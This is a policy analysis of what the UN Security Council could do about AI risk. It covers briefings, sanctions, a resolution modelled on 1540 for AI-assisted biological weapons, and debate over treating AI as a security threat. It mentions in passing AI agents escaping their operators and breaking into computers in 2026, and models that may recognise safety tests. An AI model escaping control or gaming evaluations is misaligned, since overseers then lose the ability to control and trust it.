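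Finding a threat to the peace would have gone too far, although the Council had the discretion to do so. The finding would have had little in common with the precedents, because the agents hurt nobody and did not disrupt a government. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, which Britain and the United States blamed on North Korea, disrupted hospitals across England and spread to some 150 countries, and the Council did not find that it was a threat to the peace. Members would have had trouble explaining why the Hugging Face accident, which did much less harm, qualified. The Council also had no basis for finding a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, since no state had used force.

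Bengio's claim that no member can contain the danger alone would not have established a threat to the peace, because a need for cooperation is not in itself such a threat. His worry about concentrated power is even further from what the Council has treated as a threat, at least while that power stays within one country's companies.

A worse accident could count as a threat to the peace. If escaped AI agents cut off electricity or disabled hospitals in several countries, members could cite the Ebola resolution and call the scale of the damage a threat, whoever had caused it. A smaller accident might be enough if the affected government blamed a rival and prepared to retaliate. The threat would then come from the crisis between the two states, and the Council could make its finding without deciding anything about AI in general.

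## What the Council could do about AI

The Council could take several steps on AI without first finding a threat to the peace. The table lists the main options, from mildest to strongest.

| Measure | What it requires | Who could block it | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular briefings | A willing president each time, or a Council text to make them compulsory | Seven members together, for a single meeting; any member, if the text is a presidential statement | What members know |
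| AI risks in country files | Wording in a resolution on a peacekeeping mission or sanctions | Any permanent member, or seven members together | What UN staff in that country watch for and report |
| Expert panels tracking AI | Usually no new mandate, but the Council has to keep renewing the panel | Any permanent member, when the panel comes up for renewal | Evidence of how armed groups use AI |
| Presidential statement | Agreement of all fifteen members | Any member | Agreed wording for later texts to build on |
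| Resolution requiring national laws | Nine votes, no veto and, in practice, a finding under Article 39 | Any permanent member, or seven members together | Legal duties for all 193 UN members |
| Sanctions | The same | The same | Frozen assets, travel bans or limits on trade |

The lighter measures mostly concern the use of AI in war. The heavier ones could apply to the companies that build AI, but only if the governments that host those companies consent.

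### Regular briefings and private meetings

Any president can hold a meeting on AI during its month, as France did, but getting later presidents to do the same is harder. Members removed a yearly science briefing from the Swiss statement in 2024, so a compulsory briefing on AI would probably fail too. Security Council Report suggests a voluntary pledge instead. In 2021 Ireland, Kenya and Mexico, which held the presidency in consecutive months, pledged to prioritize women's role in peace and security, and more than 20 current and former members later endorsed the pledge.

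A few members could promise a yearly debate on AI in the same way, and nobody could veto the promise. Each member presides about once every fifteen months, so four members would together hold the presidency about three times a year. But such a pledge would not be binding, and members have kept the one from 2021 unevenly. The briefings would be more useful if they covered the same questions each year, such as how many AI incidents governments knew of and how long companies took to report them.

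An informal expert group would give Council members more technical help. Their diplomats would meet UN specialists and outside experts before the Council renewed a mission or after a serious incident. The UK started a similar group on the protection of civilians in 2009, and Germany and other members started one on climate in 2020, both without a formal Council decision. Russia could stay away from a group on technology but could not prevent it from meeting.

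Members can also raise a particular incident under "any other business" at their closed consultations. Estonia, the UK and the United States did this in March 2020 after a cyberattack on Georgia. Any Council member could have done the same for Australia in September 2026, without creating a public record or accusing anyone.

The Council could also hold public meetings on incidents. After thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon in September 2024, Lebanon blamed Israel and described the attack to the Council as a cyberattack. Russia usually wants cyber questions kept in the General Assembly, but at the Council meeting that followed, it urged Lebanon to use a directory of national contacts that states had set up through the Assembly. More than 120 countries had joined the directory by October 2025. Governments could also use it to warn each other about escaped AI agents, since a government can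 ask for help with an intrusion before it knows whether a person or an agent is behind it.

### Country files, sanctions experts and a statement

The Council does most of its practical work on particular countries. It regularly renews peacekeeping missions and sanctions through resolutions that set out tasks for UN staff. Members could address AI in these resolutions where it affects a conflict, for instance by asking a mission to track AI-generated falsehoods about peacekeepers. A permanent member that disliked the wording could veto the resolution, but that would block the whole mission, so it is more likely to bargain for weaker wording.

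The Council's handling of small arms is an encouraging precedent. It first debated them as a separate subject in 1999 but did not adopt a resolution devoted to them until 2013. In the meantime it used arms embargoes and disarmament programmes in one country after another, while states wrote the general rules through the General Assembly. The Council could take the same approach to AI where armies and militias use it. But no leading AI developer is based in a country where the Council has a mission or sanctions, so this approach would not have applied to the break-ins of 2026.

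Some of the experts who monitor sanctions already report on AI. The team that watches ISIL and Al-Qaida has found that these groups use it mainly for propaganda and recruitment, according to Security Council Report. Al-Shabaab, the Somali militant group, used AI to translate its messages. ISIL tried to get past identity checks with AI-made documents and circulated advice on using tools such as ChatGPT without being detected. These uses are a long way from engineering a disease, so the reports are a helpful check on the more frightening claims, although the experts see only what governments and their own inquiries find.

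Existing sanctions might also apply to AI companies. Since at least 2015, the Council has required states to freeze money for internet hosting and related services when it supports listed terrorists. A government could reasonably treat paid access to an AI model the same way and forbid its companies to sell it to anyone on the list. It would be useful for the Council to remove any doubt by adding one sentence when it next renews those sanctions.

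However, expert panels are easy to lose. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel on North Korea, which for years had documented how the country's hackers stole money to pay for weapons. The Biden administration then launched a substitute, according to *The UN Isn’t Declining. It’s Decomposing*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Patrick and Zaritsky, 2026).

The 2024 statement on science suggests that all fifteen members might agree on little in a presidential statement on AI. Besides the cuts that individual members demanded, negotiators dropped references to anticipating scientific developments, to expert advice and to partnerships with scientists. Members might agree more easily on a short text about one practical point, such as warning a government when an AI agent has entered its systems, though the United States could still refuse it.

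### "Aware but Unwired"

The Center on International Cooperation, at New York University, thinks the Council should mostly adapt what it already has. Its September 2026 paper has the subtitle "Aware but Unwired", because Council members know about AI but have not connected that knowledge to their work. The paper identifies five gaps:

- The Council has no regular source of technical advice on AI risks.
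- It does not consistently consider AI when it deals with particular countries.
- Its existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible when AI is involved.
- Members have not worked out how AI bears on a finding of a threat to the peace.
- The Council has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, including prevention, mediation and sanctions monitoring.

The permanent members don't agree enough to create a new Council body or agenda item, so the paper recommends recurring briefings, AI in country analysis and more work by expert panels. According to the paper, the permanent members will probably resist limits on the military AI they are developing. It suggests that the Council might start with using AI to prevent conflicts and support peace operations, which would be less contested.

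On 2 September 2026, three weeks before the French briefing, Council members held an informal interactive dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. The dialogue has no official record, so outsiders cannot tell which uses members favoured or who had doubts. The subject was a sensible choice for finding agreement, because software that detects ceasefire violations, for example, takes nothing away from a permanent member. Members might still argue about who supplies the software and who sees the data.

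According to the paper, the Council has most of the machinery it needs to deal with AI but lacks the political will to adapt it. This is convincing for wars, where missions and sanctions experts already collect evidence, but less convincing for frontier AI. A sanctions panel can trace the parts of a drone after an attack, but the Council has no staff who can examine a model and no right of access to a company's records. Starting with peacekeeping is also risky, because members could spend years on uses of AI that nobody opposes and count this as progress on the dangers Bengio described.

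### What resolution 1540 requires

The Council could go much further with a resolution like 1540, the 2004 text on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. In September 2025, Morocco suggested a similar approach to AI, aimed at terrorist groups. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons could take this form.

Resolution 1540 bars states from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Every state must pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors from making, acquiring or using these weapons, or from assisting or financing anyone who tries. It must also track and guard sensitive materials, police its borders and control exports. Each government decides how to write these duties into its law. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity acting without a state's lawful authority, so the term can cover a company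 as well as a terrorist group.

AI-assisted biological weapons are therefore already illegal almost everywhere, at least on paper. A terrorist who designs a virus with a chatbot breaks the same law as one who uses a textbook. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also forbids its member states from developing such weapons by any method. A new resolution that only repeated the ban and mentioned AI would add very little. To be worth having, a resolution would also need to make governments impose duties on the people who build and supply AI models.

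### How the 1540 committee works

A committee of all fifteen Council members oversees the resolution with help from a small group of experts. The committee collects national reports and records each country's measures in a standard table. It also matches governments that ask for help with those that offer it, according to a United Nations account of its work. It has no power to enter a laboratory or punish a government.

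The Council asked for first reports by October 2004. By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent one and 157 had named a contact person, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The committee wrote to the eight missing states in June 2024, according to a United Nations statement, but the total had not risen by March 2026. Far fewer states have gone beyond reporting. A United Nations summary of a 2025 briefing mentions 48 with national plans or priorities for carrying out the resolution, and 33 requests for help from 24 countries.

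A report does not prove that a country has the necessary laws. Export controls are one of the resolution's main requirements. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had national export control legislation in March 2026, almost 22 years after the Council imposed the requirement.

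The committee is also short of people. In March 2026 it had only six of its nine experts. It also had no chair, so the United States gave the committee's yearly briefing as Council president. The experts need the committee's approval for what they propose, and any one member can block it. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. Russia wants the experts to remain under the committee's strict direction.

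Even so, resolution 1540 has lasted. UNODA reports that every Council member supported its continuing relevance at the March briefing. The committee carried out comprehensive reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022, according to a statement by its chair (United Nations, 2025), and the next is due by December 2027. The resolution has led nearly every government to report on its controls in some form, but it has done much less to establish whether those controls work.

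### The complaint about legislating for the world

Many governments thought in 2004 that the Council should not write general laws. States normally accept permanent duties by joining a treaty, and the Charter's drafters had mainly expected the Council to deal with particular crises. At a public debate six days before the vote, India warned against the Council taking on a legislative role. Pakistan, an elected member in both 2004 and 2026, objected that a body of fifteen states, five of them with a veto and nuclear weapons, was poorly suited to writing such rules. It still voted for the final text.

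Egypt made the same complaint about cyber threats in June 2024, telling members that the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body". Egypt wanted states to write the rules in the General Assembly.

Supporters of resolution 1540 had two good replies. The first was that the weapons treaties were aimed mainly at governments and left room for private networks like Khan's, and a new treaty to close the gap could have taken many years. The second was that most states had renounced biological and chemical weapons, so the Council was adding ways to reach a goal they already shared.

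The point about a shared goal also applies to AI-assisted biological weapons, but not to frontier AI in general, because states have no comparable treaty on how capable a model may be or who may build one. If the Council passed a resolution on that subject, it really would be making new law for 178 countries that had no vote, which is a strong reason to keep any resolution narrow.

### A version for AI-assisted biological weapons

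The Council would place the duties on states, and each government would then impose them on the companies in its territory. The table lists duties a resolution could contain and possible ways to check compliance.

| Duty | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make it a crime to use AI to develop biological weapons, or knowingly to supply it for that purpose | Read the national law | Someone planning mass murder will not be deterred by one more offence |
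| Test the most capable models for help with such weapons, before release and before wide use inside the company | A public institute repeats the tests | The tests contain sensitive material, and a model may recognise them |
| Protect model weights from theft | Security audits and trial break-ins | Few auditors could match a state's spies |
| Screen users and refuse dangerous requests | Inspectors send harmless imitations of such requests | Does nothing once anyone can download the weights |
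| Report serious attempts at misuse within a fixed time | Compare the company's records with its reports | The company has to notice the attempt |
| Make firms that sell custom DNA screen their orders | Inspectors place disguised orders | One careless supplier can undo the work of the rest |

The duty to screen DNA orders may be the most valuable of these, though it applies to biology companies and not AI developers. Someone who gets a virus design from a model still has to obtain the material to build it, so screening works whichever model they used, including a stolen one.

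Screening has worked in other industries. UNODA describes how the delivery company DHL checks shipments, customers and vendors against sanctions lists, audits itself and discloses possible problems to the authorities. Screening is harder for an AI company because it has no parcels to inspect, and a student's question about viruses may look much like a terrorist's.

Suppose a million people ask a model about biology in one month, and ten of them want to make a weapon. A filter catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. It flags about 1,009 people, of whom fewer than 1 per cent are dangerous. Refusing to answer all 1,009 would do little harm. If the law made the company report them all to the police, officers would have to investigate about a thousand innocent people to find the nine dangerous ones. A resolution should therefore require refusal much more often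 than reporting.

Published weights are the hardest problem because the publisher cannot screen users after release. If the resolution demanded continuous screening, it would in effect ban the most capable open-weight models. A compromise would require developers to remove dangerous biological material from a model's training data, test the model, and publish the weights only if it stayed below an agreed level of ability. Users could still retrain the model on the missing material, but they would need expertise, and the aim is to keep biological weapons from people who lack it.

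National regulators would have to check companies, and a committee would have to check whether the regulators had the law, staff and access to do so. If the committee only collected reports, as the 1540 Committee largely does, it could miss a government that had copied out a template law and never enforced it. States could also test one another's publicly available models without permission, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it tested a Chinese model's cyber abilities. To test models that a company keeps to itself, they would need access that only the company or its government could grant.

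Most countries have no frontier developer, so making them all set up a testing institute would be wasteful. The resolution could ask every state to adopt the criminal law and the DNA screening and to name a contact person, and add the other duties only for states that host developers above an agreed threshold. Poorer countries would have less reason to complain, but nearly all the extra burden would fall on the United States and China, both of which can veto the text.

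Council members could take a smaller step without a new resolution. The 1540 committee recently adopted its first voluntary guide, on export controls. It could write another on how the existing duties apply to model weights and AI services, and the 2027 review would be a good time to do so. At a meeting in Manila in March 2026, Japanese and Filipino participants already discussed how AI, chips and biotechnology now cross borders in intangible as well as physical form. A guide would not be binding, and any committee member could block it, but drafting one would show whether governments could agree on the details before they tried to make them compulsory.

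### How the permanent members might vote

The United States would be the first obstacle, since it opposes new global structures for AI, but biological weapons may be an exception. In his September 2025 speech to the General Assembly, Trump promised an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of an AI verification system. American companies that already test for biological dangers would also gain if their foreign competitors had to do the same.

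China would notice that advantage. It could easily support the criminal ban, since it asks for action against terrorists' misuse of AI, but limits on open-weight models would hurt its own companies. Export controls would also cause friction. China would probably want the text to include a right to peaceful uses of AI and to omit limits on publication or make them very weak.

Russia says each state should set its own controls, and a resolution like 1540 would largely allow that. Russia's disputes over biological weapons are a bigger obstacle. In November 2022 it asked the Council to investigate its claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, the UK and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. Negotiations on AI and biology could easily reopen that dispute.

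The Council could therefore pass a narrow resolution, but it would probably contain a clear ban, softer duties for developers and weak checks on compliance. That would still be an improvement if it made governments require DNA screening and protect model weights. It would do little about AI agents that break into other people's computers.

### Sanctions

Resolution 1540 has no automatic penalty, and a version for AI would probably have none either. To punish a government that ignored its duties, the Council would have to vote again.

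Sanctions would be easiest against an armed group that used AI in an attack, because the Council already lists such groups. They might also be possible against a small country that sheltered people selling stolen model weights. They are close to unthinkable against a country with a leading AI developer, because the United States or China would have to allow sanctions on itself.

The Council came closest to sanctions of this kind in May 2022, with a US draft resolution on North Korea. It would have listed the Lazarus Group, a hacking unit of North Korean intelligence, and called on states to stop the country's hackers from working on their territory. Security Council Report says the passages on hacking had strong support during the negotiations. Thirteen members voted for the draft, but China and Russia vetoed it amid a wider disagreement over North Korea.

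### Deadlock and the cases in which rivals agreed

The Council is poorly placed to take on a new subject. Patrick and Zaritsky report that in 2025 it passed the fewest resolutions in 35 years, partly because of four vetoes, two of them American. They also say that two of the five permanent members are waging wars of aggression. Even routine work has become difficult. In 2026, for the first time in fifteen years, members fought over whether to renew the peacekeeping mission in South Sudan.

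But the permanent members still agree on some things. On 30 November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they joined the rest of the Council in extending the 1540 committee's mandate for ten years. In June 2023 all fifteen members backed a resolution expressing concern about violence fuelled by hate speech and falsehoods, including on social media. Like the earlier findings on terrorism and disease, these texts restricted other people much more than the permanent members.

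Syria is a harder case. In September 2013, weeks after a nerve gas attack near Damascus, Russia and the United States agreed that Syria must give up its chemical weapons, and the Council unanimously required it to do so. Inspectors removed and destroyed the stocks Syria had declared. Two years later, the Council unanimously created a team to identify who was responsible for further chemical attacks. After the team blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017.

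Rivals agreed to remove a danger, but their agreement failed when investigators named a culprit. An AI resolution would stand a better chance if it began with prevention and left blame to other bodies. It should also run for many years. The North Korea panel needed regular renewal, so one veto ended it. The 1540 committee's mandate runs until 2032, and ending it early would take nine votes and no veto.

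Manulak (2026), in *The United Nations Was Built for a Multipolar World*, is more hopeful about the Council's future, arguing that a world with several centres of power may help the UN overcome old barriers to collective security. That could be true of wars without helping much with AI, because any serious limit on frontier models depends on Washington and Beijing. If those two governments agreed, the Council could make their agreement binding on all other states, but it is much less likely to bring about the agreement itself.

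### Whether debate can create law

The Center on International Cooperation sees some value in the debates even when they produce no text. It argues that repeating the same language is helping to form customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe they are legally required to. Its example is "meaningful human control", a phrase that recurs in Council debates, General Assembly resolutions and the Secretary-General's reports. As more governments use such language, others find it harder to defend the opposite position, and the words may end up in a treaty.

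States have turned non-binding principles into a treaty before. In 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles on outer space, and four years later states put most of them into a binding treaty. But the United States and the Soviet Union had both accepted the principles at the outset, and neither had to give up a programme it already valued.

Nuclear weapons are a less encouraging comparison, and probably a closer one. For decades, large majorities in the General Assembly declared the use of nuclear weapons unlawful. Yet in a 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice found that no customary rule specifically banned their use, partly because several powerful states still relied on nuclear deterrence. Speeches about human control of AI will likewise count for less if the countries with the most advanced systems act differently.

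The phrase also comes mainly from the debate about weapons, and it does not specify what a company must do before it tests an AI agent. The debates help opponents of a customary rule as well as its supporters. A state that consistently objects while such a rule is forming is generally not bound by it, and the United States and Russia have both used the Council's meetings on AI to record their objections to international control.

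## What calling AI a security threat changes

A debate in the Security Council can change how governments treat AI even if it produces no law, because holding the debate there presents AI as a matter of security. Political scientists use the term "securitisation" for the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Supporters of the security label hope it will bring attention and money, while critics expect secrecy, military control and a faster race between rivals. Governments have already applied the label to HIV/AIDS and climate change, so there is some evidence about both the hoped-for benefits and the feared harms.

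### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They focused more on how people come to treat a danger as a security matter than on whether the danger was real. A speaker with enough standing says that a danger could destroy something that must survive, such as a nation, and asks for steps outside the normal rules, such as emergency powers. The book calls this a securitising move, and it succeeds only if the audience accepts it.

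On their account, the move succeeds once the audience would regard an emergency measure as legitimate, even if the government never takes one. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, add that success shows only that the speaker was persuasive, not that the danger threatens anyone's survival. A speaker may also fail to persuade anyone of a real danger.

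The table applies the theory to the Council's briefing of September 2026.

| Element | What it means | On 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Someone whose position makes the claim credible | France as president, Bengio and the company chiefs |
| Thing under threat | What the speaker says must survive | Humanity, and people's control over AI |
| Existential threat | The danger to its survival | Loss of control and catastrophic misuse |
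| Audience | Those whose acceptance makes exceptional steps legitimate | The fifteen members, above all the five with a veto |
| Exceptional measure | A step outside normal politics | None adopted, and few requested |

The speakers clearly presented AI as a security threat. Bengio told members that they faced "an unprecedented threat", and Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to the Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. Their audience was divided. Liberia and the UK accepted much of the argument, while the United States rejected both the alarm and the idea of global control. Russia had itself spoken of an existential risk in 2025, so it objected more to the Council's authority than to the description of the danger.

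Most of the briefers' requests were also fairly ordinary. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that governments already require drug and aircraft makers to report on their products, and that similar rules for AI developers can pass through normal politics. In their view, a government or international agency would probably need securitisation before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain level of ability. Bengio's licensing proposal comes closer to that, although regulators routinely license medicines.

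Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish threat-based from risk-based security language, which helps explain the mismatch. Threat-based language describes direct harm, often from a named adversary, and justifies emergency action. Risk-based language describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions, such as safety margins. In September the briefers mostly described AI as a threat but proposed to manage it as a risk.

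Securitisation has therefore not succeeded in the Council, which has debated AI safety but taken no exceptional action on it. It has gone further in some national governments. The US government's intervention against two leading models in June 2026 was closer to an exceptional measure than anything Council members have considered.

### What supporters hope to gain

The most obvious gain is attention from people who control budgets. A technology minister who wants money for testing AI models competes with every other department, while a threat to national survival goes straight to the head of government. A security label can also speed up the response. In September 2014, one day after the Council called the Ebola outbreak a threat to the peace, the General Assembly backed the UN's first emergency health mission.

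Calling something a security threat may also help create a duty to share information. After the SARS outbreak, governments revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, and a country must now notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. Officials often defended the new rules as a matter of "global health security". The briefers wanted a similar duty for AI incidents, but governments agreed on this one in a health agency, without the Council.

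States that take on such reporting duties also need something in return. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu virus, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. States took until 2011 to agree on a system that linked samples to a share of the benefits. A government without an AI industry might make a similar complaint if it had to report every intrusion but could not use the models that would help it defend itself.

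A country that thinks only of its own security may still protect others. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that fears an attack with AI-designed germs and makes its developers limit what their models can do in biology, which makes everyone safer. Similarly, if the United States makes companies protect model weights from China, those protections also keep out terrorists. The authors note that the United States gave up its own biological weapons partly to stop rivals from acquiring them, and that states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards.

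### What critics fear

Governments tend to keep security matters secret, sometimes even from their allies. British scientists helped build the atomic bomb, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 largely cut Britain off from American nuclear information. Similar secrecy would have been harmful after the July 2026 attack. If a government had classified the records, outside investigators could not have published their findings, and other developers would have learned less about how the agents escaped.

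Security officials may also want to build the technology faster. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe an extreme version of the resulting race, in which a country bombs a rival's data centres to stop it gaining a decisive lead.

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states so often fail to act against dangers to humanity as a whole. According to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, their success depends mainly on whether the great powers are in agreement or rivalry. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Sears's work to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that the United States must develop very powerful AI before China does. The essay reports Sears's finding that when leaders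 present a danger as a matter of national security, efforts to protect humanity tend to fail, and the actions leaders take instead often make the danger worse.

This matters for the Council because its members represent nations. A speaker can ask them to protect humanity, but each ambassador takes instructions from a government that wants to know what rivals are doing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are less pessimistic than Sears. They think the result depends more on what leaders fear than on whom they want to protect. A government has reasons to cooperate if it fears losing control of AI, but not if it mainly fears falling behind its rivals.

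The security label can even weaken regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they have an almost irresistible argument against meaningful rules. It cites Vice President JD Vance's warning at the 2025 Paris AI summit that hostile foreign powers were turning AI into a weapon. The United States makes a similar argument in the Council, where it refuses to pause partly on the grounds that it needs to stay ahead.

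Rights and development may suffer too. Wæver warned in 1993 that states could use securitisation to expand their own power without good reason. Seloom (2025) finds in *Securitising AI* that Gulf governments treat AI as a security matter in ways that combine modernisation with keeping their regimes in place. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in *Existential security* whether a policy of protecting humanity from extinction would safeguard people or extend some states' power over the rest of the world. Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping is a practical example of this concern.

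Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk-based language, though they warn that it can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to watch themselves and one another. Still, a government managing a risk has less excuse to suspend normal rules than one fighting an enemy.

### What followed for HIV/AIDS

In January 2000 Vice President Al Gore chaired the Council's first meeting on a health issue, HIV/AIDS, and the Council adopted a resolution on the disease that July. UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, estimated that annual funding for the disease in poorer countries rose from about $300 million in 1996 to about $10 billion in 2007. President George W. Bush's programme, PEPFAR, began with a promise of $15 billion over five years, and the US government credits it with saving some 25 million lives.

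It is hard to tell how much of this the security label caused. Drug prices fell sharply after Indian manufacturers offered cheap copies, patients campaigned for treatment, and governments set up the Global Fund in 2002. Bush presented PEPFAR to Congress in 2003 as "a work of mercy", not as national defence. The label probably helped bring AIDS to the attention of people who could pay for a response, but the money might have come without it.

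In *Has Aid for AIDS Raised All Health Funding Tides?* (2009), Jeremy Shiffman and colleagues measured what happened to other health programmes as aid for HIV/AIDS grew, using figures that donor governments report to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The share of health aid that went to HIV/AIDS rose from about 5 per cent in 1998 to nearly half in 2007, while the shares for general health systems and reproductive health fell. Total health aid was growing quickly, so a smaller share did not always mean less money, but donors still favoured HIV/AIDS over clinics that could have treated many diseases.

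Some of the security claims about AIDS turned out to be weak. Officials had said that infection rates in African armies were several times higher than among civilians and that the disease might bring down states. Alan Whiteside, Alex de Waal and Tsadkan Gebre-Tensae reviewed the evidence in *AIDS, Security and the Military in Africa* (2006) and found it much more mixed. For example, many armies tested recruits and rejected those with HIV, so young soldiers could start out with lower infection rates than other people their age.

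Stefan Elbe gave the best-known ethical objection in *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006). Elbe accepted that calling AIDS a security threat could bring money and political support, but warned that it could also move the response from doctors and charities to soldiers and intelligence agencies, which could override the rights of people with the virus. Governments might also give scarce drugs to soldiers and officials first, because they mattered more to the survival of the state. The label could also work against activists, who had spent years trying to persuade the public not to see people with HIV as a threat.

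### What followed for climate change

Britain brought climate change to the Council in April 2007. Pakistan, speaking for the developing countries in the Group of 77, objected that the subject belonged with the General Assembly and the UN's development bodies. Small island states disagreed, since rising seas could leave some of them uninhabitable. The results have been modest. The UN set up a small unit on climate and security in 2018, some missions gained climate advisers, and the Council mentioned climate in resolutions on particular countries. But Russia vetoed the one general resolution that came to a vote.

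The effect of security arguments on climate policy varied with the kind of argument used. In *The Securitisation of Climate Change* (2016), Thomas Diez, Franziskus von Lucke and Zehra Wellmann compared the United States, Germany, Mexico and Turkey, tracing who made security arguments and which policies those arguments helped to justify. In the United States, arguments about national security persuaded defence planners but did not produce a comprehensive climate law. German speakers put more emphasis on risks to people and the planet, which helped them defend ambitious climate policies. Four countries are too few to separate the effect of the arguments from other influences, such as Germany's strong green movement.

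In an experiment reported in *A Public Health Frame Arouses Hopeful Emotions about Climate Change*, Teresa Myers and colleagues (2012) had more than a thousand Americans read an article that presented climate change as an environmental, health or national security problem. The health article was the most likely to make readers hopeful, while the security article risked angering those who already doubted climate change. The researchers measured feelings immediately after reading, not effects on policy, but the result gives reason to doubt that security language will win over sceptics.

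### A technology that companies sell and armies want

The promise of funding is the best part of the HIV/AIDS record, but it is also the part that carries over least to AI. When governments spent money on AIDS as a security threat, the money went towards fighting the disease. Unlike HIV, AI is something that companies sell and armies want, so much of the money spent on it as a security threat may go towards building more powerful AI.

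Climate change is a closer comparison because companies profit from fossil fuels and armies burn a great deal of them. But an army would use a clean fuel that worked just as well. With AI, it may want the dangerous ability itself, since an agent that can break into a foreign network is also a useful weapon.

Elbe's worry about soldiers and intelligence agencies applies more strongly to AI than it did to AIDS. Armies had no particular talent for treating a virus, but intelligence agencies have some of the best computer security experts, so ministers would have good reasons to put those agencies in charge. Shiffman's finding also partly applies. A small country has only a few officials who understand AI, and any time they spend on escaped agents would leave less for schools, hospitals or discrimination.

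The German experience suggests that governments should talk about shared risks and avoid naming an enemy. This is harder with AI than with carbon dioxide because the leading AI developers are in two rival states, but governments can still do it when discussing accidents. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants an agent that ignores its operators, and their September agreement on an incident channel shows that they can treat at least this part of the problem as shared.

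### What researchers have found about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied how Americans talk about AI in 25 texts from government, technical organisations and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted the codes and noted which appeared together. Public bodies differed widely. Regulation made up 20.3 per cent of the codes in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and 3.3 per cent in a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Militarisation made up 1.6 per cent of the codes in the order and 10.7 per cent in the report, which referred to China 696 times.

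The authors conclude that an institution's job shapes its language, with defence bodies looking for adversaries and civilian departments looking for risks. They also suggest that threat language was more common under Trump's first administration than under Biden's, but call the evidence inconclusive. Scientists mostly described a danger to humanity. If the authors are right, a country's speech to the Council depends partly on which ministry drafts it, and a defence ministry's draft may focus on rivals.

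Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025 and measured which words appeared near "safety" more often than chance would predict. The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. Guo and Zhang argue that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. Governments that agree on "AI safety" may therefore mean different things by it.

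The European result is much better supported than the American one. Guo and Zhang moved a 15-term window through the texts, so a word that occurs once appears in about 15 windows. "Health" appears in 975 windows in the European texts, while "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 in the American ones. The American link between safety and engineering therefore seems to rest on a single mention of each word. The Chinese link to stability rests on 135 windows, or roughly nine mentions.

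Their broader conclusion, that these differences make coordination prohibitively difficult, is also too strong. States with very different legal systems follow the same rules on aircraft accidents. Governments might well interpret a Council text that merely called for "safe AI" differently, but a duty to warn a government when an agent has entered its computers would be harder to misread.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) offers a reason why people accept the label more readily for some kinds of AI than for others. People who use a commercial product every day can weigh a frightening story against their own experience, but almost nobody has experience of a future superintelligence. On this view, Bengio's task in September was harder than it looked, because the real accidents he described involved products from companies whose chatbots many diplomats probably use.

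All of this research is about language more than results. Jakaria's *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation* likewise analyses 44 academic, policy and media documents. Such studies can show how people present AI, but not whether a security speech led to more safety testing or more military spending. To find that out, researchers would need something like Shiffman's work on health aid, with figures for what governments spent on safety testing and on the military before and after they began calling AI a security threat.

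### When the regulated brief the regulators

Three of the four briefers in September were company chiefs. Besides the suspicion that their warnings were marketing, critics have reason to worry that people whom governments may regulate were helping to define the problem. Executives can steer a discussion without saying anything false, by dwelling on dangers that their own tests address and leaving out questions such as who should pay when an AI agent causes damage.

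Public statements by influential people matter more when a subject is new. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat examine how such people have turned AI into a political concept that can mobilise others. Companies also adapt their security arguments to the audience. In a 2025 submission to the US government, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Amazon argued that national security was best served by "technological dynamism and open markets". An executive who asks the Council for common safety standards may belong to an industry that is asking Washington for lighter rules.

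The argument for hearing from the companies is that they hold the information. Only OpenAI had the full records of what its agents wrote to one another in July, and ambassadors had to hear the company's account before they could question it. France also limited the executives' influence by inviting Bengio, who criticised them to their faces, and Delangue, whose company had suffered the attack. The members then adopted nothing, so the companies cannot have shaped a rule in their own favour.

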